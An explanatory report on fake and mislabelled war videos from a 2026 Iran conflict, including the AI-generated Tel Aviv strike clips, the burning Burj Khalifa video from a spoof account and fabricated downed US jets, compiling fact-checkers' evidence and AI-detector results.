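Reposts dropped the notice along with the caption, as had happened with the Nakroos carrier video. On 3 March Abdulruhman Ismail, an X user who describes himself as a photojournalist, presented the clip as Tel Aviv "stripped of illusion". Alt News recorded about 3.8 million views for this post. Another X user wrote in Arabic that Israel was burning and that the afternoon nap had flown away. On Facebook, an Australian user told readers that the footage "has been verified as genuine", although the original caption had said the opposite.

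The clip also reached TikTok, YouTube and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, according to the Euronews fact-check *Did you spot these fake videos about the Iran war?* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2026). In the Balkans, Šehović found it on the Facebook page of the news portal Tutinske novine, where it had 38,000 views, and on several other pages, where it had tens of thousands each. On 6 March, when the video was at least three days old, an association of Turks in Serbia posted stills from it on its page and said that the attack was "currently underway".

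After fact-checkers exposed the clip, Ismail left the post up. He wrote that the video might not be real but that the devastation it evoked was, and that it mirrored what Palestinians had lived through. By the time JTA reported this, the post had 4 million views. Ismail was at least open about the fake, but a repost without his later comment would still look like a report from Tel Aviv.

### Whether the view counts belong to the same clip

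Most of the fact-checks are clearly about the same video. Lead Stories, Alt News and AAP found an original with the same AI notice. Alt News, Euronews and JTA discuss the copy that Ismail posted. Alphonso and Alt News found the clip in the same Times of India report. The Quint's *AI Clip Passed off as Real Visuals of Iran's Missile Attack* examined a post with the same caption as the one Alphonso embedded, apparently from the same X account. That post had only about 61,000 views.

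The clip that BBC Verify found in more than 300 posts is very probably this one too. The timing matches, the clip was already on all the main platforms, and both BBC Verify and Euronews reported that Grok had identified it as real. However, Copeland described it only as missiles striking Tel Aviv to the sound of explosions, which would fit several fakes.

The New York Times reported a larger figure, 20 million views, for a fake video of Iranian missiles raining down on Tel Aviv. *A.I. Videos Distort Damage From Iranian Strikes* (Schonauer, 2026) repeats the figure in a one-sentence summary that does not identify a post or explain the count. It would take five posts as popular as Ismail's to reach 20 million. The newspaper may have added up many copies, found a bigger post than the fact-checkers did, or meant a different video. The ten-second clip is the most likely candidate, since no other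 fake of Tel Aviv had as many views in the fact-checks of early March, but the match is unconfirmed.

There were other candidates. On 1 March, before the clip existed, the Israeli open-source analyst Tal Hagin flagged an AI video of destruction that dated from June 2025. Telegram channels linked to the IRGC shared "apocalyptic footage" of a missile barrage, apparently filmed from a window beside an Israeli flag. ASL19 concluded that this footage was AI-generated because the rooftops repeated the same pattern. Euronews noticed duplicated rooftops in the ten-second clip, and AAP noticed a misshapen flag, so the two may well be the same video. However, ASL19 did not mention the Instagram original, and an AI generator could produce the same errors in two different videos.

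An earlier AI-generated picture of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv drew 27 million views in June 2025, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. That is more than the highest figure for the 2026 video.

### The newsrooms and public figures who believed it

The Times of India, one of India's largest newspapers, used the clip in a video report whose headline began "Israel Erupts In Fiery Blitz". Alphonso wrote that the newspaper had misreported the video as a real incident, but according to Alt News, the paper credited the footage to Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, and described it as unverified.

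Both descriptions can be true, because a report with a disclaimer may still have a headline that states the attack as fact. The disclaimer makes the error less serious, but the newspaper still chose to illustrate a real day of strikes with a video it could not verify. If the newspaper was right to credit Press TV, then Press TV had also helped spread the clip. That would not mean Iran made it, since the original was on Instagram under an AI notice.

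Live Hindustan, another Indian outlet, presented the video as real on YouTube without naming a source. TV9 Bharatvarsh, also Indian, used it in a report and later deleted its X post.

HonestReporting (2026), a pro-Israel media monitoring group, wrote that a former French ambassador to Israel, whom it did not name, had fallen for the clip. The clip's general resemblance to Tel Aviv seems to have been enough to fool the former ambassador, who presumably knew the city. HonestReporting also reported that Bushra Shaikh, a British commentator, had posted the video and then taken it down.

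### The evidence against the clip

The strongest evidence is the original upload, which carried an AI notice and a caption that described the scene like a prompt. Three newsrooms traced the clip to an upload with the notice, and none reported an earlier copy without it. The notice alone would not be conclusive, since an account could in theory label real footage as AI-generated. Some reposts also claimed that the clip showed an attack on the morning of 3 March, which is impossible if it was online on 2 March, as Lead Stories found.

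The picture contains errors that viewers can check themselves. Malashenko pointed to parked cars that were deformed although nothing had hit them, and Alphonso, Atkinson and The Quint all noticed warped solar panels on the roofs. Neither the cars nor the panels should bend before a blast reaches them. Low picture quality might blur their edges, but several newsrooms saw the same distortions. AFP, whose findings JTA summarizes, also noticed an Israeli flag hanging in the air without a pole.

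The smoke is harder to interpret. Above what looked like a badly damaged site, it drifted off in batches within seconds and formed strange shapes, whereas smoke from a burning building normally keeps rising from its source in a continuous column. But wind and successive explosions can break up smoke, and few viewers have watched enough missile strikes to know what is normal. The orange colour that Paternoster and Schumann found unnatural is even weaker evidence, because light and burning material can both tint smoke. Alt News objected that the missiles seemed to explode before touching anything, but some real warheads do that too.

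Euronews also noted the lack of sirens. The caption included a request for sirens, so if it really was the prompt, the generator did not follow it completely. The lack of sirens alone would not prove that a video is fake, since anyone who reposts a video can change its soundtrack.

Lead Stories then ran the clip through four AI detectors. Hive Moderation gave it a 98.3 per cent probability of being AI-generated, Sightengine 98 per cent, Illuminarty more than 90.7 per cent and AI or Not 79 per cent. Other fact-checkers tested their own copies, some with the same tools:

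| Detector | Malashenko | Alphonso | The Quint | Šehović |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation | 98.3% | 99.3% | over 99% | 99% |
| Sightengine | 98% | not reported | about 93% | not reported |
| Illuminarty | over 90.7%, for one frame | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| AI or Not | 79% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | not reported | 100%, from one model | "conclusive", from one model | not reported |

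The nine or ten published scores all agree, but they are not independent proofs. The detectors may have been trained on similar collections of AI videos and so make the same errors. The Sightengine scores differ by about five points for what is apparently the same clip, perhaps because the newsrooms tested copies of different quality. Alphonso and The Quint each reported the result from only one of DeepFake-O-Meter's models, so readers cannot tell whether the others agreed.

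The 79 per cent score from AI or Not would leave a cautious user with some doubt. But AI or Not gave the 14-second carrier clip from November a much higher score than Hive Moderation did, so neither tool always gives the higher score.

Hive Moderation and Sightengine both suggested that OpenAI's Sora had made the video. The clip's length slightly supports this. PolitiFact (2026) noted that Google's Veo could produce only eight seconds at a time, so a continuous ten-second shot would be too long for a single run. However, an editor could have joined two shots, or another generator could have made the video. The original caption did not name a tool, so Sora is a reasonable guess based on two programs' classifications.

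### A Tel Aviv marina with a Dubai hotel

Another ten-second clip, also from 3 March, shows a harbour at night from a balcony with an Israeli flag. A rocket falls and causes a huge explosion. Ahmed Wael Hamdan, an X user who says he is a journalist from Gaza, posted it claiming it showed Iranian rockets in Tel Aviv and drew 1.4 million views, according to Alt News. A Pakistani journalist's post of the same video had about 50,000.

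Sarah Thompson (2026) exposed the clip in *Fake Video Does NOT Show Supersonic Iranian Rockets Really Striking*, a Lead Stories check, by comparing the scene with the real waterfront. Tel Aviv has one marina, almost completely surrounded by a breakwater, and beyond it is the open Mediterranean. The nearest land in that direction is Cyprus, at least 150 miles away. The marina in the clip has no breakwater, and behind the boats are a lit strip of land and then another coastline with its own lights.

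A glowing, sail-shaped tower stands on the right of the clip. Google Lens matched it to the Burj Al Arab, a luxury hotel in Dubai. No such building appears in a 2021 drone video of the Tel Aviv seafront, and Thompson used Street View and Google Earth to confirm that none had been built since. The setting does not match the hotel's surroundings in Dubai either, so the clip cannot be real footage of Dubai with the wrong caption.

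Another sign that the clip was fake is the bang, which comes at the same moment as the flash even though the explosion is far from the balcony. Sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so a real recording would have a noticeable gap. Alt News also pointed to the calm voices and steady camera. These are weaker clues, since people react differently to danger and a phone can rest on a railing. Thompson noticed that the water reflected the explosion but not the bright rocket above it.

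Neither outlet found the marina clip's original upload or an admission from its maker, the kind of evidence that best showed the daytime clip was fake. A viewer could still reject the marina clip in a few minutes by checking a map.

### A night barrage and a collapsing building

On 12 March an Instagram user posted a video of missiles falling on a city at night. The user wrote in an Arabic caption that Iranian missiles were raining down on central Israel and causing widespread destruction. Six days later Stew Peters, an American podcaster whom JTA describes as antisemitic, reposted the video on X, remarking that life could be "so unbelievably beautiful".

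Thompson (2026), in *Video Purportedly Showing Iranian Missiles Striking Israel At Night Is AI Generated*, used the Instagram user's watermark on Peters's copy to find the earlier post. That version was much sharper than the copy on X, which made the errors easier to see. In the lower right corner, a small structure with people around it seems to crumble, then stands intact again. The tall buildings on either side of the explosions bob up and down relative to each other, whereas camera shake would move the whole skyline together.

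Hive Moderation rated the video only 67.7 per cent likely to be AI-generated, a score that could reasonably be called inconclusive. The building that repairs itself in the clip is stronger evidence that it is fake. Thompson gave no view count for either post, so the clip's reach is unknown.

Instagram users said that a video of a collapsing building showed a hypersonic missile strike in Tel Aviv on 12 March, a day on which Iran did strike Israel. One caption repeatedly used cautious phrases such as "appears to show" and "some reports", which made a fabricated event sound like careful journalism. Sharon (2026), in *Iranian hypersonic missile destroys Tel Aviv building?*, found no news outlet that had used the footage.

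Debris falls onto the road and vanishes a few seconds later. After the blast, part of the building is rubble and the rest has gained a new side. A real collapse might expose a wall that viewers could not see before, so the missing debris is the better clue. The AI detectors Sightengine and Hive Moderation scored the video at 89 per cent and 99.9 per cent respectively. Sharon did not report how many people had viewed it.

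A similar clip had been circulating for at least a week by then. On 4 March, *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026), from the German international broadcaster DW, reported that a clip of a missile hitting a building in Tel Aviv had more than 1 million views on X. The antennas on the roof collapse before the missile reaches them, and one building topples onto another without damaging it. DW and NewsMeter describe different errors, and nothing shows that they examined the same video, so the view count applies only to DW's clip.

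Other fakes showed wider destruction or more important targets. An AI video of the "total destruction" of Jerusalem had unnaturally uniform rubble and distorted buildings, according to ASL19. In early April, mostly pro-Iranian accounts shared an AI clip of an explosion at the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. The Express Tribune's *Viral video claiming to show Iranian strike on Mossad HQ* (2026) debunked the clip.

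### Panic at Ben Gurion Airport

Ben Gurion, Israel's main international airport, was an obvious setting for stories about people trying to flee. On 12 March an X account called Iran Breaking News posted a video of a chaotic indoor crowd. In the caption, travellers demanded tickets and flights and said they would not wait for Iranian missiles to crush them.

The video shows a real crowd at a cinema complex in Jerusalem, not at an airport. Alphonso (2026), in *Unrelated Videos Falsely Linked To Iranian Strikes On Tel Aviv*, searched for frames from the video and found it in a Times of India report on YouTube from 20 July 2025. The report showed a brawl the previous night at the complex, Cinema City, between Arab cafeteria workers and dozens of Jewish teenagers who had chanted "death to Arabs". The X user had invented the demand for flights. Alphonso gave no view count.

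Dale's CNN article mentions a different airport video, an AI-generated scene of panicked people fleeing an attack. *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026), by the Hong Kong fact-checking project Annie Lab, later examined what may be the same video. Annie Lab traced the video it examined to a Facebook post of 8 March, a few days before Dale's article. The 29-second video consists of five clips and includes explosions on the tarmac and people running down a corridor. The date and subject fit, but Dale's description is too brief to confirm the match.

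The most useful clue was the lamp posts, which are plain grey in the video but red and white, with a different design, in photographs of Ben Gurion. Within seconds, a parked truck also disappears, a new building appears, and tights appear under a worker's shorts. The same worker's vest has "FLORA" on the back, which does not match the companies licensed to handle aircraft there. Annie Lab could not rule out other uniforms, so the vest is weaker evidence than the disappearing truck.

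Ten days after the Facebook post, debris from intercepted missiles severely damaged three private jets at the airport, Reuters reported. The video predates that incident, but the damage made later claims about the airport more believable. On 9 August an X account called Iran Mil Updates presented the old video as footage of a new strike, in a post that received more than 2,200 likes and 600 reposts. Annie Lab found no official report of a recent attack.

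An account with the same name had posted another supposed hypersonic strike on the airport on 11 March. Alphonso judged that video to be AI-generated because DeepFake-O-Meter gave it a score of 99.99 per cent. He listed no visual errors and found no original, so there is much less evidence of AI generation than there is for the August post.

New versions kept appearing. On 24 September an X user posted a video of a roof exploding and people screaming, and claimed it showed a missile strike on Tel Aviv's airport, although the interior looked more like a shopping centre. The Italian fact-check *Questo video di un attacco iraniano all’aeroporto di Tel Aviv è falso* (Facta, 2026) concluded that the video was AI-generated and found no verified report of such an attack.

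### Old disasters under new captions

Some of the most dramatic videos of "Tel Aviv" were real recordings of other disasters. On 1 March, an X user posted a video of an enormous fireball with a caption thanking Iran. Weyand (2026), writing for PolitiFact, identified it as the chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, in August 2015. PolitiFact later confirmed this by publishing a frame from the X post beside one from a BBC video uploaded on 14 August 2015.

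Another video of 1 March showed real Iranian missiles over Israel, but it dated from October 2024, when Iran launched about 180 of them. Weyand traced it to a post by an Israeli military correspondent. Only the date was wrong, which is why such footage can deceive people who know the region well.

The most viewed piece of recycled footage in these fact-checks, with more than 4 million views, supposedly showed missiles striking central Tel Aviv. It actually showed fans of the Algerian club CR Belouizdad celebrating with fireworks. Paternoster and Schumann matched the scene to Al Mokrani Square in Algiers. Euronews had already debunked the video in 2023, when users said it showed an Israeli attack on Gaza.

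Several other clips were real footage with false captions. EBU Spotlight found that video of a fire at a Glasgow railway station on 8 March was presented as a blaze in Tel Aviv within hours. Aerial footage of ruined streets showed the Turkish city of Kahramanmaraş after the 2023 earthquake. A video said to show a crowd fleeing missiles in Tel Aviv was filmed in the city's Habima Square in April 2025, when people ran because they mistook an arrest for a terrorist attack. AAP FactCheck's *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* debunked a video said to show Israelis dragging their luggage across a field to leave the country. It showed people arriving at Hellfest, a French music festival, in June 2025.

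In September, relabelled footage could still draw more views than an AI fake. That month an X user posted footage of two towers on fire under a black cloud and claimed that Iranian missiles had just hit Israel. Martínez Martínez (2026), in *Videos de un avión derribado y un edificio en llamas desinforman*, a check for the Mexican site Grupo Animal, found that the fire was in Dubai. The post had more than 766,000 views, about forty times as many as an AI-generated scene from Tel Aviv that she debunked in the same article.

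## The Burj Khalifa on fire

The best-known fake of Dubai shows the Burj Khalifa, the world's tallest building, in flames while a crowd seems to run towards it. Iran had been attacking the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, since 28 February, but nothing hit the tower. The video became associated with an X account whose handle included the word "spoof" and whose display name was that of a real Iranian. Users also shared at least three other AI-generated videos of the tower and a photograph of it in fog.

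Copeland reported that the video had drawn tens of millions of views but did not name a post or explain the count. The only copy with a published view count had 50,000. If the total is right, nearly all the views came from posts that no fact-checker described.

Copeland did not quote a caption either, so the link to the spoof account depends on what the video shows. Four fact-checking teams examined a video captioned with a claim about 1,800 missiles. Their combined descriptions include a burning Burj Khalifa, public chaos and people moving through the frame. This is very probably the BBC's video, since none of the other clips the teams debunked clearly shows both a burning tower and a crowd.

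### A spoof that lost its label

Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Burj Khalifa On Fire Amid US Attack On Iran*, identifies the account as @MojtabaSpoof. It posted the video on 2 March with the words "We fired 1,800 missiles at the Burj Khalifa" and added that every one had hit. By that day the UAE's defence ministry had counted only 174 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles fired at the whole country, about a tenth as many. The caption reads like a joke about Iranian boasting.

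But the account's display name was "Mojtaba Khamenei". X shows the display name in bold and the handle beside it in grey, so someone scrolling past would notice the name first. The account also had a blue badge, which X sells to subscribers but many people still take as proof of identity.

X's rules, which should have prevented the confusion, require a parody account to carry a label, use a different profile picture from the person it imitates, and put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of its name and in its biography. The naming rule dates from April 2025, according to Social Media Today. The fact-checkers quoted the account's name as beginning with "Mojtaba", which seems to break that rule whatever the handle was. None of them reported whether the account had a parody label.

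The timing also helped, because Mojtaba Khamenei's father had died two days earlier and the son did not become supreme leader until 8 March. He had kept a low profile and never held public office (Najdi, 2026, *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?*), so few people outside Iran could have known how he wrote. Some X users thought he was dead, and DW (2026) found a post with 2.6 million views claiming that American strikes had killed him too.

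There was probably no well-known genuine account to compare with the spoof. On 12 March the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2026) still described the supreme leader's X account as new. Even that account looked suspicious because X listed its location as the Netherlands. Whoever ran it may have been using a VPN, a service that can disguise a user's location.

A repost then made the first-person joke look like a news report. Thai PBS's *Video claiming Iranian 1,800-rocket attack on Dubai’s Burj Khalifa is AI‑generated* examined a copy on X in which someone had changed "We fired" to "Iran fired" and added hashtags such as #USAirForce and #Netanyahu. Beneath the video, X credited the source by its display name, "Mojtaba Khamenei", and not its handle. The repost looked well sourced to anyone who didn't follow the link, which led to a note from other users calling the video AI-generated misinformation.

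Some fact-checks also left out that the supposed Iranian source had "spoof" in its handle. The Quint gave the account only as "Mojtaba Khamenei", and BOOM (2026) called its owner "a verified X user", though both were right that the video was fake.

A similar account had fooled people in June 2025. After Israel bombed Iran's state broadcaster while the presenter Sahar Emami was on air, an X account in her name, with a blue badge, invited users to follow it for "real ground realities". That post drew 3 million views. The account carried X's "commentary" label but claimed to be her "original and real account", and it posted several AI-generated videos. *An X account is impersonating an Iranian journalist* (Tuquero, 2025) found that X's rules allowed such accounts and did not address imitators who spread false information.

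Nobody has established who made the Burj Khalifa video. The spoof account is the earliest poster the fact-checkers identified, but it may have copied the clip from elsewhere. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said several fake war videos on the platform contained metadata from OpenAI's Sora, according to BOOM, but there is no report that he named this one.

### The evidence against the video

The Quint and BOOM both noticed that people in the crowd merge with one another as they move. This is the clearest visible error, since neither smoke nor poor compression would normally make two pedestrians become one. The Quint also found the texture of the whole clip too smooth, which is a weaker clue because phones and social media platforms smooth real footage as well.

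Thai PBS instead noted that the tower's lower part differs from the Burj Khalifa on Google Maps, which is hard to explain in real footage of such a heavily photographed building. The smoke repeats in loops, the flames cast no natural reflection on the glass, and the source of the fire seems to float away from the tower. Thai PBS also said that a fire this large would have visibly broken the façade, which is reasonable but depends on how long the fire is supposed to have burned.

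AI detectors also classified the footage as AI-generated. Lead Stories and Thai PBS both got a score of 99.9 per cent from Hive Moderation, but Thai PBS checked the video, whereas Tereszcuk uploaded a picture for Lead Stories, apparently a still from the post. The Lead Stories score therefore doesn't take into account the movement, where the merging figures show that the clip is fake. The Quint also ran the video through Hive, which gave it over 99 per cent, and three of the models in DeepFake-O-Meter classified it as AI-generated.

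Other evidence was enough to show that the tower had not burned. Tereszcuk found Reuters photographs of the Burj Khalifa undamaged after Iran's missiles reached Dubai. Tereszcuk did not give the exact times they were taken, and a photograph can only rule out an earlier attack. But searches of Google News and Yahoo News found no report of a strike on the tower, which would have been major news.

DFRAC's *Viral Video of Missile Attack on Burj Khalifa is AI-Generated* examined a video of a missile strike followed by a fire, which may or may not be the same clip. The Indian fact-checkers contacted two people living in Dubai, who both said that no such attack or fire had happened. For an event this large, the residents' accounts are better evidence than a detector's result.

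### Other fakes of the tower

A different video shows a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa and causing a huge explosion. Bram Vandendriessche of the Belgian broadcaster VRT, whose work EBU summarized, attributed it to "a slightly older AI model" because the debris and smoke looked like a cartoon and everything was less detailed than in reality. He based this on the video's style, not on a test, so it does not identify the tool.

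Another clip shows the tower falling over. It opened a compilation that a Facebook user in the Philippines posted on 1 March, a day before the spoof account's post. The compilation then showed panic in Iran and missiles hitting trucks in a desert. VERA Files' *Video of Burj Khalifa collapsing, Iran missile attack AI-GENERATED* (2026) pointed out that the skyscraper tips over in one piece, with no dust and no effect on the city around it. Real towers break up as they fall. The other scenes also contain errors, including a woman without a face and Iranian flags that are partly blue.

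Hive scored that compilation at 99.8 per cent, but VERA Files did not report a separate score for each scene. The post had 679 shares and 2,000 reactions, a minor reach compared with the video of the burning tower.

In the two-jets video, a pair of aircraft fly past the Burj Khalifa, explosions sound in the distance, and fire and smoke rise where something has landed. The tower is unharmed. Sharon (2026), in *Explosions near Dubai's Burj Khalifa?*, found no news outlet using the footage and noticed that the hands of the person filming were distorted. The AI detectors Hive and Sightengine scored it 99.7 and 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated, respectively. The X user who posted it, with a caption about people "running helter-skelter", later deleted the post.

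The same clip may have circulated with a second claim. In *AI-Generated Clip Viral as Iran Attacking US Bases Near Burj Khalifa*, Mehrotra also spotted a distorted hand in the first few frames of a video that users said showed strikes on American bases. Hive indicated that the video was AI-generated, but only some of the DeepFake-O-Meter models did. Mehrotra did not mention any jets, so it is only a guess that the two clips are the same.

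The earliest fake was a still image that was on Facebook by 28 February, the first day of the attacks. It shows the tower engulfed in flames, with burning debris falling and people leaving the area past emergency vehicles. Full Fact detected Google's SynthID watermark in the image.

That result applies only to the picture. It resembles the viral video, and many AI tools can animate a still, so someone could have made the video from it. Lead Stories also listed Full Fact among the organisations that had investigated the same claim. But nobody published a comparison of the picture and the video, and none of the four teams that checked the video reported testing it for SynthID.

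Other buildings in Dubai also appeared in fake videos. On 3 March an X user posted a video of a burning plane and terminal with the comment "Dubai Airport boom boom". Payne (2026) reported in *Video Does NOT Show Burning Plane, Airport Terminal In Dubai* that an online detector rated the video 99.8 per cent likely to be AI-generated. An Iranian strike had hit the real airport, but an official there described the damage as minor.

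On 11 March a YouTube user posted what was described as "leaked" drone footage of the Burj Al Arab hotel on fire. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Burj Al Arab In Jumeirah Burning*, reported that one detector gave the clip a 100 per cent score, while a second tool found flaws resembling those of ordinary computer-generated imagery, which an artist builds by hand in 3D software. Payne used the second explanation in the headline. The clip is fake, but it may not be AI-generated.

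### Real smoke over Dubai

Authentic videos from 28 February had already shown smoke rising near the Burj Khalifa. Lokmat Times' *Burj Khalifa Hit by Iran Missile?* (2026) cited witnesses who said an Iranian Shahed drone had struck very close by. The authorities said they had intercepted the attack and that it had caused no damage or injuries. VERA Files likewise attributed the smoke to interceptions over the downtown district.

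Accounts of what happened at the tower differ slightly. VERA Files reported a precautionary evacuation, whereas officials quoted in Oneindia's *Iranian Drone Hits Burj Khalifa In Dubai?* said that the building was accessible and its light shows were continuing. Both could have been true at different times. Lokmat Times and Oneindia also asked in their headlines whether the tower had been hit, though neither reported that it had. A reader who saw only the headline and then the AI video could easily have taken the video as proof of a strike.

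There was real damage elsewhere in Dubai. Debris from an intercepted drone started a small fire on the outside of the Burj Al Arab but injured no one. Lead Stories, citing Reuters, dates the damage to 28 February, and the UAE's official news agency reported the fire on 1 March. A fire on the Palm Jumeirah, an artificial island shaped like a palm tree, injured four people. The Burj Al Arab fire happened two days before the spoof account's post, and some people probably confused the two buildings because of their similar names.

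### What residents were allowed to post

The UAE restricted what people could publish about the attacks, including genuine footage. On 28 February, its Public Prosecution warned residents not to circulate rumours or material from unknown sources, and said that anyone who created or reposted such content could face charges. On 6 March, Attorney-General Hamad Saif Al Shamsi warned the public not to photograph or share damage from projectiles and shrapnel. Aletihad's *UAE Attorney-General warns against sharing incident site images, misleading digital content* (2026) carries the official text, which also describes AI-generated scenes of missile strikes as a criminal offence if meant to mislead.

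A week later, the UAE Attorney-General ordered 10 arrests. Aletihad's *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026) reports that the case involved both real footage of interceptions and AI clips of "strikes on prominent landmarks". The Burj Khalifa video would fit that description, but the prosecutors did not name any clip. They argued that even real footage could spread confusion, help hostile media and reveal the country's defences. The Attorney-General ordered 25 more arrests on 15 March, and Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026) reports that some of the accused had praised "a hostile state".

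The penalty was at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000. Dubai police warned of fines twice as large. The National (2026) reported that by 20 March, Abu Dhabi police had separately arrested 109 people on suspicion of filming incidents and posting misleading information.

These rules may have helped the fakes by making honest witnesses more cautious. EBU reported that some well-known Germans in Dubai said they had deleted material because they were unsure what they could post. Meanwhile, many influencers were posting much the same message, that the city was safe, and people abroad asked whether they were being paid. The head of Dubai's culture authority was still denying this in September, according to *Sheikha Latifa denies social media users were paid for positive posts* (Al Shouk, 2026). Viewers who suspected that reassurance from Dubai was paid for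 or compelled had less reason to believe a resident who said the tower was fine.

The smoke and the hotel fire explain the video's initial spread better than the rules do. The video was on X by 2 March, four days before the Attorney-General warned against filming damage and well before the arrests. Only the general warning of 28 February and the existing rules for influencers applied by then.

### The "CIA headquarters" in Sharjah

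Another video, of smoke pouring from a blackened high-rise, was real but more than ten years old. Users shared it thousands of times on X, Facebook and Instagram, claiming that Iran had hit the CIA's headquarters in Dubai. Full Fact's *Footage of 2015 fire shared with false claims* traced it to an October 2015 fire in an apartment building in the neighbouring city of Sharjah.

Full Fact found the same video on YouTube from that month, with an Arabic title naming Sharjah, and other recordings of the fire from different angles. A blue strip down one side made the building easy to recognise, and Full Fact located it on Google Street View. Its lower half has had lighter cladding since the fire, but the viral clip shows the old cladding, so it was not filmed in 2026. Full Fact could not verify the wider claim that Iran had hit a CIA site in Dubai.

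Maram Susli, an Australia-based commentator known online as Syrian Girl, was among those who posted the clip. Summers (2026) found in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* that her account had also shown the Burj Khalifa, the Burj Al Arab and the Palm Jumeirah supposedly on fire. The Burj Khalifa picture was a photograph of the tower surrounded by fog, which a British newspaper had explained in 2015. Iranian attacks had damaged the other two sites, which made the false claim about the tower easier to believe.

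On 28 February a Facebook user shared old missile footage as an attack on Dubai. The video, captioned "Dubai under attack", drew more than 89,000 views, but Tabassum, of the Bangladeshi fact-checking outlet Dismislab, found that it showed an Iranian attack on Israel and that the Israeli military had posted it in 2025. By the autumn, users were presenting fires in the UAE as fires in Israel. Martínez Martínez debunked a post that placed the Dubai tower fire in Israel, and about two weeks later, on 9 October, Full Fact published *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026).

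## American jets shot down or wrecked

American aircraft did come down in this war, and people who posted fake videos of wrecked jets often tied them to a real loss. Some of the videos were AI-generated, but the most-viewed ones were recordings of combat simulation games. An AI detector rated one of these recordings 88.5 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

### What the United States really lost

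The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged after 28 February. Of these, 49 were drones, including 45 MQ-9 Reapers. Iranian fire brought down only three of the 14 crewed aircraft lost outright. Kuwaiti forces shot down three by mistake, American forces destroyed six of their own during a rescue operation in Iran, and two crashed. The numbers may change, partly because some losses could still be classified.

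Five incidents matter most for the fakes:

| Date | Aircraft | What happened | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Three F-15E fighters | Kuwaiti forces shot them down over Kuwait by mistake | All six ejected safely |
| 19 March | One F-35A stealth fighter | It made an emergency landing after reported Iranian fire | The pilot had shrapnel wounds |
| 3 April | One F-15E fighter | Iranian forces shot it down over Iran | American forces rescued both |
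| 3 April | One A-10 attack plane | It crashed after enemy fire hit it | American forces rescued the pilot |
| Early June | One Apache helicopter | An Iranian drone struck it | Not reported |

Accounts differ on what brought down the three F-15s in Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti "air defenses", while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Downed over Iran, A-10 Crashes in Region* blamed Kuwaiti F/A-18 jets. CENTCOM put the incident at 11:03 p.m. Eastern Time on 1 March, when it was already 2 March in Kuwait.

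According to Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026), US Central Command dated the loss of the F-15E over Iran to 2 April, while most news reports say 3 April, probably because of the time difference. The second crew member spent almost two days in Iran. Lee and Toropin (2026), of the Associated Press, reported Trump's announcement of the rescue early on 5 April. Iran's military headquarters said that the rescue had failed and that its forces had destroyed two C-130 transport planes and two Black Hawk helicopters. According to the American account, US forces themselves destroyed two transport planes and four smaller helicopters.

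### AI-generated wrecks

The F-35's emergency landing was the basis for at least two AI clips. CNN's *US F-35 damaged by suspected Iranian fire makes emergency landing, sources say* (Britzky and Liebermann) cited two sources who believed Iranian fire had hit the jet. A CENTCOM spokesman confirmed only that it had landed safely and that an investigation was under way.

Social media users shared a 15-second video of a man shining a torch on a crashed fighter, with a caption that included wording copied from CNN. The caption said the jet had made an emergency landing, which contradicted the video. Varma's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as One of Iran Downing American F-35 Jet* compared the wreck with the manufacturer's photographs of the F-35 and found that the two aircraft looked different. Hive Moderation gave the clip a 99.9 per cent score for AI-generated content and suggested that Google's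 Veo had made it.

The SynthID test was more informative, because Google's checker found its watermark in both the sound and the picture. A watermark in the picture alone might mean that somebody had edited real footage with a Google tool, but finding it in both makes it much more likely that Google's generator produced the whole scene. The 15-second clip is too long for a single eight-second run of Veo, so its maker probably joined or extended shots.

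A video of abandoned American jets and military vehicles in a field had the same caption. In *Video Of Destroyed, Abandoned US Fighter Jets Is AI-Generated*, Das (2026) noticed the odd shape of one jet's nose and wings. Hive classified the video as AI-generated with 99 per cent confidence, and SynthID again detected watermarks in both sound and picture. Das and Varma may have examined the same video, because the caption and results match, but they described the scene differently. Neither reported a view count.

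On 5 March, a Threads user posted a video of what looked like a B-2 bomber on the back of a truck and wrote that Iran had shot it down and was parading it through the streets. The Congressional Research Service's list includes no lost B-2. A real B-2 has a wingspan of 52 metres, but the aircraft in the video is only about as wide as two motorway lanes, so it could hardly be more than a small drone or a model.

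That comparison comes from Google's chatbot Gemini, which Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real American B-2 Bomber Shot Down*, asked to analyse the clip. Anyone can check the wingspan against a photograph of a road. Gemini's other visual objection, that the plane looked "floaty" and its lighting did not match the street, is more subjective, though poor blending of an object with its background is a common fault in composite pictures.

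Hive rated the B-2 video 100 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but Google's checker found no watermark. According to Gemini, Google's tools had not made the clip, but failing to find a watermark doesn't prove that. Its response also left open the possibility that an artist had made the scene with ordinary computer graphics. The video is certainly fake, but the evidence that AI made it comes mostly from Hive.

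A still picture of a downed B-2 was easier to trace. It shows Iranian soldiers leading three captured Americans away from the bomber, though a B-2 has a crew of two. One soldier seems to have three hands. Full Fact's *Image showing US B-2 supposedly ‘shot down’ by Iran is fake* (2026) reported a SynthID watermark and found that the picture seems to have first appeared on an X account whose owner said it was a parody. As with the Burj Khalifa video, people then shared it without saying it was a joke.

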